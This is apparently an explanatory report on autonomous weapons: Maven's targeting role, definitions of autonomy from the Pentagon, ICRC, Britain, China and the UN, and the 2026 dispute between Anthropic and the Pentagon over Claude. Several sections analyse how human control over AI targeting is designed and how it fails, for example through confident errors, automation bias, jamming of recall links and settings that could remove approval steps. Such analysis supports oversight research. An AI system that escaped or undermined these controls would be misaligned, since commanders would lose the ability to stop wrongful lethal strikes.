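The figure of 13,000 targets, which Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, is about 340 a day. It also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available, so it cannot be attributed to Maven alone. Palantir's claim, reported in Stan (2026), *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, would mean a thousandfold saving in labour if the 50 planners worked 40-hour weeks. That is ten times the saving in the exercises, and the claim comes from the company that sells the software. None of these figures measures accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates.

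The American admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March 2026 that humans always decide whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, likewise denied in October that AI picks the targets. Klare writes more cautiously that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike.

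These statements can be true even if software does much of the choosing. The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. An officer who picks from such a list makes the final selection after the software has discarded most of the alternatives. Maven still has little autonomy in engaging targets, because it cannot attack until someone gives the order. That requirement does not establish how carefully anyone can check 1,000 targets in a day.

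### Capable weapons that attack on their own

Brimstone, a British missile for use against armoured vehicles, was an early step towards combining intelligence with autonomy. Its operator can assign it an area instead of a particular target. It then searches the area with a high-resolution radar, and can reportedly recognise buses, cars and buildings as things it must not attack. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen described it as the only guided munition in service that could select targets itself. It distinguishes more kinds of object than a Harpy does, but still looks for only one class of vehicle.

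The use of a weapon in combat does not prove that it chose its own targets, even if it can. In April 2016, Azerbaijan used the Harop, a successor to the Harpy, against six Armenian military targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including artillery and a bus full of volunteers. The Harop has a fully autonomous mode, but Azerbaijan's forces reportedly used its other mode, in which an operator watches through the weapon's camera and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

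The best-known later case is from Libya. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had used Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel classed the drones as lethal autonomous weapons and wrote that they could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had picked its own target or killed anyone. Drones in Ukraine have since prompted many more such reports.

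Such claims are hard to confirm because a drone's wreckage looks much the same whether or not a person approved the attack. Firm evidence would have to include the weapon's settings, its communications during the attack, or its operators' testimony, and armed forces seldom publish any of these.

### Narrow conditions as a substitute for intelligence

The simple weapons in the right-hand column can act alone because their designers and users have made the task easy. Target-recognition software has long relied on a few distinctive features, such as the height and shape of a tank, the speed of a missile or the sound of a submarine. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a review which found that such software worked reliably in good weather and against a plain background, but produced many more false detections in bad weather or clutter. Image recognition has improved greatly since the 2010s, when that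 was the state of the art, though the analysts who use Maven still check its labels.

The risk of a wrong attack depends heavily on the weapon's surroundings. Suppose a program mistakes one in every thousand civilian vehicles for a tank. In a stretch of desert with two civilian vehicles, the chance of a wrong attack is about 0.2 per cent. In a town with 5,000, the program would make about five mistakes. To make the weapon as safe in the town as in the desert, engineers would have to cut its error rate to one in 2.5 million, or its users could keep it out of the town.

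Users can limit where and when a weapon operates and what type of target it attacks. Simple rules work well at sea, where there are fewer things to hit by mistake. The warship-mounted Phalanx can fire at fast attack boats as well as missiles, while Centurion, the land version, engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or causing other damage.

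The type of target matters just as much. A working radar can be identified by its signal, which few other things emit. Operators of the newer Israeli loitering munitions seem to reserve the fully autonomous mode for radars and to prefer human supervision against armoured vehicles and other high-value targets.

People are harder still to classify. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can detect a person three kilometres away in daylight, but it relies on heat and movement and cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to fire without approval. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to shoot. According to DODAAM, every buyer was using that mode by 2017. Some lawyers argue that the autonomous mode could be lawful where nobody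 expects civilians, such as the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, because restricting where the gun is used would make up for its inability to tell people apart.

Time limits help because the facts that justified a launch can change. If an area was empty of civilians at launch, it is probably still empty when a missile arrives four minutes later. A commander can be less sure of that after nine hours, which is how long the newest version of the Harpy can circle.

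A landmine is confined to one place, but it can stay active long after the fighting ends. Its rule for detonating may work while soldiers are fighting over a field, but the mine may later kill farmers who return there.

A weapon with narrow limits still depends on intelligence, which people have to supply beforehand. Before launching a missile such as Brimstone, the operator must judge whether there are civilians or friendly forces in the search area. If that judgement is wrong, or the enemy has parked its tanks among lorries of a similar shape, the missile may not be able to correct the mistake.

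Maven's users could not narrow their task in the same way. According to the White House, the targets in Iran included more than 2,000 connected with command and control, 1,500 with air defence and 1,450 with industry. A weapon can recognise a radar by its signal, but a command post can look like an ordinary office building. Analysts or software must combine many kinds of evidence to find one, and a fixed rule about speed, shape or signal would not be enough for a weapon to attack it unsupervised.

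## Do official definitions of autonomous weapons require intelligence?

Most official definitions require only that a weapon can pick and attack targets without further help from a person, which weapons as simple as Phalanx and the Harpy can do. Lundgren and Wood call this the "standard view". A smaller group of definitions, which they call the "demanding view", also requires the weapon to understand its orders, learn or adapt. A government's choice between the two views determines whether its promises about autonomous weapons apply to any weapon it owns.

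*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions that states and international bodies had put forward by 2020. Only the French and Chinese definitions stressed learning. The British definition required understanding, which is different from learning and arguably a harder test to meet.

### The standard view

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator can watch and override also count if they can attack without waiting for the operator. The definition sets no standard for how well the weapon chooses targets. As Lundgren and Wood note, it covers purely mechanical devices as well as the most sophisticated AI.

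The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revision barely changed the definition, apart from replacing "a human operator" with "an operator". Lundgren and Wood still quoted the 2023 wording in November 2026.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must check the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, they must test it again. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them.

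The directive exempts some weapons from that senior approval, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks. Phalanx, which is autonomous under the directive, would therefore not need the approval. The directive does not apply to mines.

American policy sets these conditions but does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out in correcting news reports to the contrary. The primer describes these weapons slightly more narrowly than the directive does, because it mentions "sensor suites and computer algorithms", and a mine with only a pressure plate has neither.

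The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also takes the standard view. Its 2016 definition covers any weapon with autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC deliberately included some existing weapons so that governments could study what makes some of these acceptable and use what they learned to judge new ones.

### The demanding view

Britain's definitions required the most intelligence. In a 2011 doctrine note, the British military expected autonomous systems to be, in effect, self-aware and to understand a situation as well as a person could. The 2017 doctrine required them to understand "higher-level intent and direction". British diplomats had explained in 2016 that such a system would understand what a commander wanted and, more importantly, why. If an officer told it to keep a road open for a convoy, it would have to work out that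 it should remove a roadblock, but that destroying a bridge on the route would defeat the purpose, even if enemy soldiers were standing on it.

According to Lundgren and Wood, a 2022 doctrine publication on air power replaced the 2017 wording with a softer definition that is still narrower than the standard view. The 2022 publication repeats that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft and no intention of developing any.

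China's 2018 paper for the CCW listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough of a charge to kill.
- It works without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Only the last of these five characteristics concerns intelligence. The fourth describes a weapon that the law of war already forbids, because nobody could use it and still distinguish soldiers from civilians. In 2022 China kept the five characteristics but presented them as features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and added a category of acceptable ones that stay under human control.

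In 2011, the Chinese armed forces had used a very different definition, which described a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. That definition requires some intelligence, but it doesn't require the weapon to be unstoppable or indiscriminate.

Taddeo and Blanchard proposed their own definition, based on computer science. It distinguishes a machine's internal states from the rules by which it moves between them. Phalanx's computer changes its internal state whenever it updates the predicted path of an approaching object. Its rules determine what it does with the prediction, and it cannot change them, whereas a machine that learns can.

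Under their definition, an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its internal states in pursuit of a goal, without another agent's direct intervention. It "may also" be able to change its rules. People must deploy it to exert physical force, and it must be able to identify, select or attack a target by itself. Lundgren and Wood treat this as one of the most fully developed versions of the demanding view, but it requires much less than the British or Chinese definitions because learning is optional.

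### Four weapons under five definitions

A landmine, Phalanx, the Harpy and a hypothetical learning drone show the differences most clearly. The drone patrols an area for several hours, selecting and attacking vehicles on its own. After each strike, it revises its rules for recognising them. Its crew can recall it, and nothing in its software represents the reason for destroying the vehicles.

| Weapon | US directive (2023) | ICRC (2016) | Britain (2017) | China (2018) | Taddeo and Blanchard |
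|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Fits the wording, but the directive excludes mines | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Harpy | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Learning drone | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Neither the British nor the Chinese definition covers any of the four examples. The drone does not meet the British definition because it learns what a lorry looks like but does not understand a commander's purpose. It does not meet the Chinese definition because its crew can recall it and it attacks only certain vehicles. The landmine comes closer to meeting the Chinese definition, since it is lethal, unsupervised, indiscriminate and very hard to stop, and fails only because it cannot learn.

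Taddeo and Blanchard exclude the landmine because it has no goal. They call it "automatic" because it explodes when something presses on it. Phalanx and the Harpy are harder to classify, but Taddeo and Blanchard accept that a system following fixed rules can be autonomous. Their example is a sensor that detects an incoming object and an algorithm that fires to destroy it, which closely resembles Phalanx.

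Governments can also narrow the standard view without mentioning intelligence. In 2017 the Netherlands limited its definition to weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch. That covers the Harpy but leaves out Phalanx and the learning drone, because their crews can intervene. Norway excluded highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time. Both governments based their definitions on how much control people keep, so a weapon with little intelligence could be included or excluded.

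### Renouncing weapons that nobody has

A demanding definition allows a government to renounce autonomous weapons without giving anything up, because no existing weapon meets it. Its armed forces can keep buying weapons that choose their own targets and call them "automated".

Britain's Brimstone missile can search an area and pick out vehicles to attack, so in that mode it fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon. It did not count as autonomous under Britain's 2017 doctrine, however, because it does not understand a commander's intent. Britain's statement that it had no fully autonomous weapons was correct under its own definition but would have been false under the Pentagon's. Article 36, a British campaign group, objected that such statements could look progressive without limiting what Britain might develop. In 2018, a House of Lords committee found that the British definition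 was out of step with those of its allies, which depended on whether people intervened rather than on what the machine understood.

Narrow definitions also limit what a proposed ban would cover. China told the CCW in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of lethal autonomous weapons, but a ban based on its five characteristics would not have covered any weapon in the table. France said in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons "do not currently exist". It defined them as having no human supervision at all and no link to the chain of command, and it expected them to be self-learning.

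A government may adopt a demanding definition in good faith, to prohibit a dangerous machine before anyone builds it. Taddeo and Blanchard acknowledge that this can put regulation ahead of technology, but they still think it is a mistake, partly because it draws attention away from weapons that already exist or soon will. Russia instead used the supposed novelty of autonomous weapons to argue against a preventive ban, saying in 2017 that people understood them too poorly to justify one.

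The British test has also become harder to apply. In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard thought it very unlikely that AI systems would ever understand higher-level intent. Language models like those in Maven can now turn a loosely worded request into a plan, and it is unclear how an official would decide whether such a model understands the request or only behaves as if it does. Under the standard view, officials can regulate a weapon without answering that question.

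### Is the standard view too broad?

Lundgren and Wood prefer the standard view but find three faults in it. First, it could cover animals and even people. Armies have trained dogs to attack, and American researchers in the Second World War tried to use bats as incendiary bombs. A human soldier also selects and engages targets without further input, and military planners sometimes describe soldiers as parts of a larger system.

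The second fault concerns the word "can". Read strictly, it excludes a weapon that is temporarily broken, so a jammed sentry gun would not be regulated until someone repaired it. The third fault is that the definition covers too wide a variety of systems. It includes a missile-armed drone, but it might also include a chatbot that chooses people online and sends them propaganda, if "engage" can mean posting a message.

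Lundgren and Wood deal with the first two through small changes. Their definition covers "machine-based weapon systems" that can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time, "if properly functioning". They deal with the third by treating this definition as a base to which lawyers and officials add the details a particular rule needs. For example, a rule might apply only to weapons that target people, or only to those that move, operate in swarms or learn after deployment. Intelligence is one of these optional details, so a weapon can be autonomous without it.

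A broad definition causes the most trouble if a government wants to prohibit everything it covers. A complete ban under the American wording would take Phalanx away from navies that depend on it to stop missiles. But a government can define a weapon as autonomous without banning it. The Pentagon's directive covers Phalanx but exempts it from senior approval. In a working paper for the UN talks in August 2026, the ICRC (2026) likewise recommended different limits for different weapons. It would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restrict the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Phalanx could remain lawful under these rules as long as its crew used it against missiles.

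### Should the definition mention learning?

Taddeo and Blanchard consider the American and ICRC definitions the most comprehensive, but criticise them for leaving out adaptation. Their first reason is that weapons increasingly rely on AI, which can adapt, unlike older software with fixed rules. A definition without adaptation would not capture what is new about these weapons.

Their second reason is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A weapon that keeps learning after this review is no longer the one the reviewers approved. Suppose they test a recognition program on 10,000 pictures of lorries, and it mistakes ten of them for tanks. If the program then revises its rules after every strike, the measured error rate applies only to the earlier version.

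They also expect adaptation to make it harder to control a weapon and to decide who is responsible for what it does. They think a precise technical description of learning would help, because it would discourage people from imagining that the machine has a mind.

Lundgren and Wood reply that a definition should not settle in advance whether autonomous weapons are lawful. In their view, a weapon that can rewrite its own programming in the field almost certainly cannot pass the necessary tests, and its unpredictability would also break the rule against weapons whose effects nobody can limit. If the definition required learning, every autonomous weapon would therefore be unlawful, and the only remaining debate would be how to ban them.

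This objection is strong against a definition that requires learning in the field, as China's does, but weaker against Taddeo and Blanchard's, in which learning is optional. Lundgren and Wood go too far when they argue that even the ability to change internal states would make a weapon illegal. Any computer that tracks a moving object changes its internal states, and navies have tested and used such computers for decades.

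Both sides would also benefit from distinguishing programs that learn only before use from those that keep learning during use. Engineers can train an image-recognition program in a laboratory, freeze it so that it does not change during use, and test it like any other program before anyone installs it in a weapon. The legal problem that Taddeo and Blanchard describe mainly concerns programs that keep learning after the review. The Pentagon's directive requires new tests even for those programs and leaves open the possibility that they will pass.

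Lundgren and Wood also object that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition leaves out attacks on computer networks and radio signals because it requires physical force. They further object that the definition depends on why people deploy a machine. An armed drone on a reconnaissance flight would not count as an autonomous weapon until its crew changed the mission, and a self-driving car would become one if an insurgent used it to ram the gates of a base.

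In another respect, the definition is looser than the standard view. It requires a weapon to identify, select *or* attack a target by itself, whereas the American definition requires it to select *and* engage one. Read literally, the looser definition could include a homing missile that pursues an aircraft a pilot has chosen.

### The American "semi-autonomous" category

The Pentagon puts such missiles in a separate class, semi-autonomous weapons. Its directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A bill in the U.S. Congress uses almost the same definition and states that a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets on its own and point them out to its operator.

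The category matters because semi-autonomous weapons do not need the extra senior approval. The philosopher Heather Roff objected in 2014 that the Pentagon had not made clear what "select" includes. If selecting does not include detecting a target, readers may assume that a person detects it and overlook the ethical and technical questions that arise when a machine does. The ICRC avoided this ambiguity by listing searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection.

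The physicist Mark Gubrud made a related criticism, arguing that a weapon could have every ability needed to attack on its own and still count as semi-autonomous if it needed only a person's go-ahead. For example, a weapon might find twelve vehicles, dismiss four as civilian, rank the other eight and recommend the first. If an operator presses a button to approve the recommendation, then under the directive the operator has selected the target. The weapon therefore counts as semi-autonomous, even though it did most of the narrowing.

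Gubrud is right that the category indicates little about a weapon's abilities, but it does reflect a real restriction, since the weapon in the example cannot fire until someone presses the button. The greater danger is that this restriction might be easy to remove. If only a software setting separates the two classes, an army could buy a weapon as semi-autonomous and later use it as an autonomous one. The 2023 directive partly addresses this by denying the exemption to any weapon designed with an autonomous mode.

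The phrase "specific groups of targets" is also unclear, because the directive does not define how specific a group must be. An operator who selects a column of six tanks has clearly picked a group, but one who selects "enemy tanks in this valley" has described a category, and the weapon will determine which objects belong to it.

### The text that the UN experts agreed in 2026

The CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components that operate together. The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without a human operator intervening. This description does not mention artificial intelligence, learning or understanding, so it fits the standard view.

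Before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the group understood the paragraph's description to depend on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. On this reading, the Super aEgis II sentry gun would be a lethal autonomous weapon even if every buyer kept it in the mode that waits for approval, because it can fire without approval. The UN description is therefore based on a weapon's built-in ability to act alone, while its autonomy on a given day also depends on what its users allow.

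He also said that a "specific group" of targets is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category and it selects which objects to attack, it still counts as autonomous. Under the UN text, the operator who asks for "enemy tanks in this valley" is therefore using an autonomous weapon.

Machine learning appeared in the preparatory drafts as something to restrict. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, called on states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change the limits of its mission without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". It also called for measures against biased data and against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The draft covered weapons whether or not they could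 learn, but would have placed an additional restriction on those that did. This approach addresses Taddeo and Blanchard's concern about unpredictability without making learning part of the definition.

The word "lethal" caused more disagreement than intelligence did. In September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, one draft explained it as the capacity to kill a person, and added that a weapon still counted even if used only to destroy objects or cause injury. The explanation changed during the week, and delegations continued to disagree. Lundgren and Wood find the 2026 wording far too broad, because almost any weapon can kill. Even an interceptor that only shoots down missiles could kill people if the debris fell on a town.

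Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) raises a different problem, about which components count as part of a weapon system. Earlier drafts of the definition covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. The chair said the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts it.

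The looser wording matters for networks in which no single machine does everything. Suppose a satellite detects a vehicle, a program on the ground identifies it as a missile launcher, and a distant battery fires at it, with no person involved. Together, they select and engage a target, although none of them does both. All the intelligence may be in the program, which is not a weapon. Sari warns that states might have to review such components under Article 36 merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack, and that these components might differ from one attack to the next.

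### What the Review Conference decided

The expert group sent its report to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on binding rules. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a legally binding agreement by 2026. Human Rights Watch had argued in September, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that the experts' text understated their progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

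The conference did not agree to open negotiations on legally binding rules for autonomous weapons. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), reports that the members told the expert group to continue drafting rules until 2028 and left it to the group to recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to ABC News. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate had openly said that there was no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Türkiye had joined the consensus on the experts' report but insisted that the group's work should not become a step towards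 a binding treaty. Austria took the opposite view, complaining that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the report at the last minute and warning that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes.

These disputes were mainly about whether to accept binding limits, not about how intelligent a weapon must be. The definition is not final. The chair called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", and the paragraph allows for future understandings, so governments could still add exclusions or stricter criteria before 2028.

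## How can a highly capable system be kept from acting on its own?

Under the UN experts' working text, a weapon is autonomous if it can attack without an operator, even if its users never let it. People can limit what a weapon does on its own without making it less intelligent. Engineers decide whether it must wait for a person's approval before it fires, and commanders' orders narrow what it may do on a particular mission. A company that sells an AI model may also forbid some uses of it by contract.

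### Six ways to limit a capable weapon

Suppose an army is looking for a rocket launcher that is shelling a town from a wooded valley. A program monitors the valley through several drones' cameras and distinguishes launchers from lorries better than any analyst. It could also direct an armed drone. The launcher drives away five minutes after each salvo. The program takes one minute to find it, and the armed drone takes two minutes to reach it.

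An approval step makes the program wait until an officer authorises its next action. This limits its autonomy in engaging targets but delays the strike. If the drone waits on the ground while the officer takes three minutes to check the video, the strike comes after six minutes, and the launcher has gone. If the program may send the drone towards the valley during the check, the strike comes after four minutes. The officer makes the same decision either way, so designers can save time by requiring approval for the strike but not for the flight.

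Designers must also choose what triggers the pause. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish checkpoints, where a program always stops at a fixed step, from escalation, where the program determines when a person should step in. They write about office software, but the difference matters for weapons too. Escalation saves time because the officer sees only the doubtful cases, but it fails when the program is confident and wrong. A program that is 99 per cent sure a school bus is a rocket launcher would not pause, but with a checkpoint the officer would still see the bus. Safin and Balta recommend checkpoints for steps that need review whatever the program's output, and an attack is surely one of those.

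A designer can go further and leave the program unconnected to the weapon's firing circuit. The program then has no autonomy in engaging targets, and changing a setting cannot give it any. It can still search the valley day and night without supervision. Safin and Balta call a similar arrangement an "autonomous monitor"; their example is a program that scans new laws and posts summaries but cannot change any official record. But someone must pass each target to the weapon's crew by hand, which takes time, and one mistyped digit in a map reference can move the aim point by a kilometre.

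An officer can limit where and for how long a weapon may attack unsupervised, for example by letting the program strike alone only inside the valley and only for an hour. The launcher then escapes if it crosses the ridge, and if the search takes six hours, the officer has to renew the permission five times. Renewing it is a nuisance, but each time the officer can check whether villagers have come back to the valley. A small fuel tank enforces a time limit reliably because no software can extend it. A boundary on a map is less reliable because a drone may not detect that it has crossed the line if the enemy is jamming its satellite navigation.

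A fixed list of target classes limits what the program may select, for example to one model of launcher. This restricts a highly capable program the most, because it can recognise targets that are not on the list. It might correctly recognise that the enemy has bolted rocket tubes to an ordinary lorry, but it would not be allowed to attack. The same rule protects harmless lorries that the program mistakes for armed ones.

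A veto or recall link lets the program start an attack under an officer's supervision. It adds no delay when the program is right, since nobody has to approve the attack. But the officer has to keep watching, and the enemy may detect the radio signals or jam them. Designers must decide beforehand what the drone does when it loses the link. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can protect the launcher by jamming, but if it carries on, jamming removes the officer's control.

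People are also bad at supervising systems that act very quickly or very slowly. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that missile defences react faster than anyone can follow, while an undersea vehicle crossing the deep ocean does so little that its operator's attention drifts. In a swarm, too many machines act at once for one person to track.

Devitt proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before a mission, setting out what the machine may do. She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they want in case they later cannot decide for themselves. Commanders would write the directive with experts and without time pressure. They would prepare with simulations, slowed down for fast weapons and sped up for slow ones, so that they could judge each decision at a human pace.

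Such instructions can limit any part of autonomy that commanders think of, for example by forbidding attacks within 200 metres of a building. However, they add no supervision during the mission, take time to prepare, and may fail in situations nobody foresaw. Devitt accepts that a directive may not account for everything a machine does, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient's directive governs the patient's own body, while a commander's would govern attacks on other people. Doctors who carry out a patient's directive also understand its purpose, whereas a machine might apply the wording of a commander's directive without understanding its purpose.

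### One targeting task, five roles for the officer

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can treat an agent's autonomy as "a deliberate design decision", separate from its capability. They imagine repeatedly asking an agent to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy, keeping its model, tools and computer the same and changing only the user's role.

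At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help, such as a summary. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for something consequential. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can watch the agent and switch it off but cannot otherwise influence it.

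The same five roles fit the search for the rocket launcher.

| Officer's role | What the program does | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Labels the vehicles in any video the officer opens | Plans the search, identifies the launcher and orders the strike |
| Collaborator | Drafts a search plan and searches half the valley | Edits the plan, searches the other half and orders the strike |
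| Consultant | Plans and runs the whole search, but asks whether to start with the roads or the woods | Answers questions, comments on the findings and authorises the strike |
| Approver | Finds the launcher, picks an armed drone and prepares the strike | Approves or rejects the strike |
| Observer | Finds the launcher and strikes it | Watches, and can only shut down the whole program |

The program recognises launchers equally well in every row. From operator to approver, the officer does less and less of the selecting, but the drone still needs the officer's permission to fire. Only the observer's version can fire without it. Under most official definitions, that version would be the only autonomous weapon of the five, provided that no setting let the others fire alone.

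The five roles leave out one that is common in weapons, that of a person who can cancel a single strike. The officer in the earlier radar example, who had ten seconds to cancel a shot, held this role. That officer has more control than an observer, who can stop one strike only by shutting everything down, but less than an approver, who can prevent a strike by doing nothing.

Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so a second program could approve a weapon's strikes without any human approval. A rule for weapons would therefore have to specify that the approver is a person.

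They recommend the operator level for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver level for many decisions where mistakes do little harm. By that advice, an officer who orders lethal strikes should be an operator and do much more than give a final yes or no. They also warn that users who only approve may stop paying attention.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate. An agent with new tools or surroundings would need a new certificate. But their test again partly mixes autonomy with capability. Testers would first let the agent work alone and rate it at the top level if it succeeded often enough. Otherwise, they would add more and more help from a user until it did. An agent could therefore get a low rating because its designers had built in approval steps or because it was bad at the task.

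### Scoring capability and permission separately

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give each system two scores in *Separating Capability from Permission*. The researchers all work for the oil company ExxonMobil, which needed a way to decide how much freedom to give its AI agents.

| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Permission (A): what the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result | Do one small task each time a person calls it |
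| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and complete a task that a person has defined | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or other safeguards |
| 4 | Work out how to reach an open-ended goal | Act alone within goals and limits that people set beforehand |
| 5 | Run a whole operation for long periods | Make and carry out decisions under a general policy |

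Reviewers first score the system's capability. That score sets the highest permission level it can receive, so a C4 system can receive at most A4. Reviewers then judge whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible damage, whether anyone could undo the system's actions, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower permission level. If it is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

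Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company holds one level below their caps. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is C4 because it can do the whole job by itself, but it runs at A3, with a person approving the important steps, because a mistaken repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is C3 but may only give advice, because nobody can independently check its conclusions and a wrongly sized piece of equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well.

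The reasons for restricting the second system apply even more strongly to the program that hunts the rocket launcher. Nobody can undo a strike, and the officer may not learn what the vehicle was until afterwards. The program might score C4 for capability but be given only A2 autonomy, with people firing the weapon, or A3, with the program firing it after an officer approves.

Speed matters more in the valley than in an oilfield, but Zheng and colleagues do not list the harm from acting too late among their considerations. A Phalanx crew facing an incoming missile cannot delay even a minute, let alone the extra hour that an engineer can usually spend on a report.

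Phalanx also shows that the cap is only a recommendation, since systems can be given more freedom than it allows. Detecting an object and predicting whether it will collide with something is close to the bottom of the capability scale, where the highest permission is A1. Navies give Phalanx far more freedom than that, and a landmine, which is even less capable, also exceeds the cap. Zheng and colleagues say elsewhere that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a narrow scope, as Phalanx does, but their fixed caps don't allow this.

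Safin and Balta object to treating the choices as independent. They compare autonomy with "agency", which is what a system can perceive and affect, regardless of how well it chooses. When a system works alone, no person is there to correct its errors, so its designers should restrict what it can affect to what it can handle reliably. This advice is about which combinations are wise, so it is compatible with Feng and colleagues' claim that designers *can* set autonomy separately. The army could follow this advice by letting the program search alone without access to weapons, or by connecting it to weapons that fire only on an officer's order.

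### The dispute over Claude

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) tested whether a supplier can limit a weapon's autonomy by contract. The department had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. They allowed some uses that were off limits to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations.

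In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two, which were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model once the military had it, so it was relying on the Pentagon to keep its word.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not argue that it was. At a meeting on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Two days later, Amodei replied publicly that the military, not private companies, makes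 military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The accusation about a veto rested partly on a meeting in December 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. He described this as an approval role in operational decisions, though on his account it would have covered only uses that the contract otherwise ruled out. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

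In response, President Trump ordered all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March, he designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. At the February meeting, he had also threatened to do almost the opposite by declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without restrictions.

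Hegseth had used two different laws for the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

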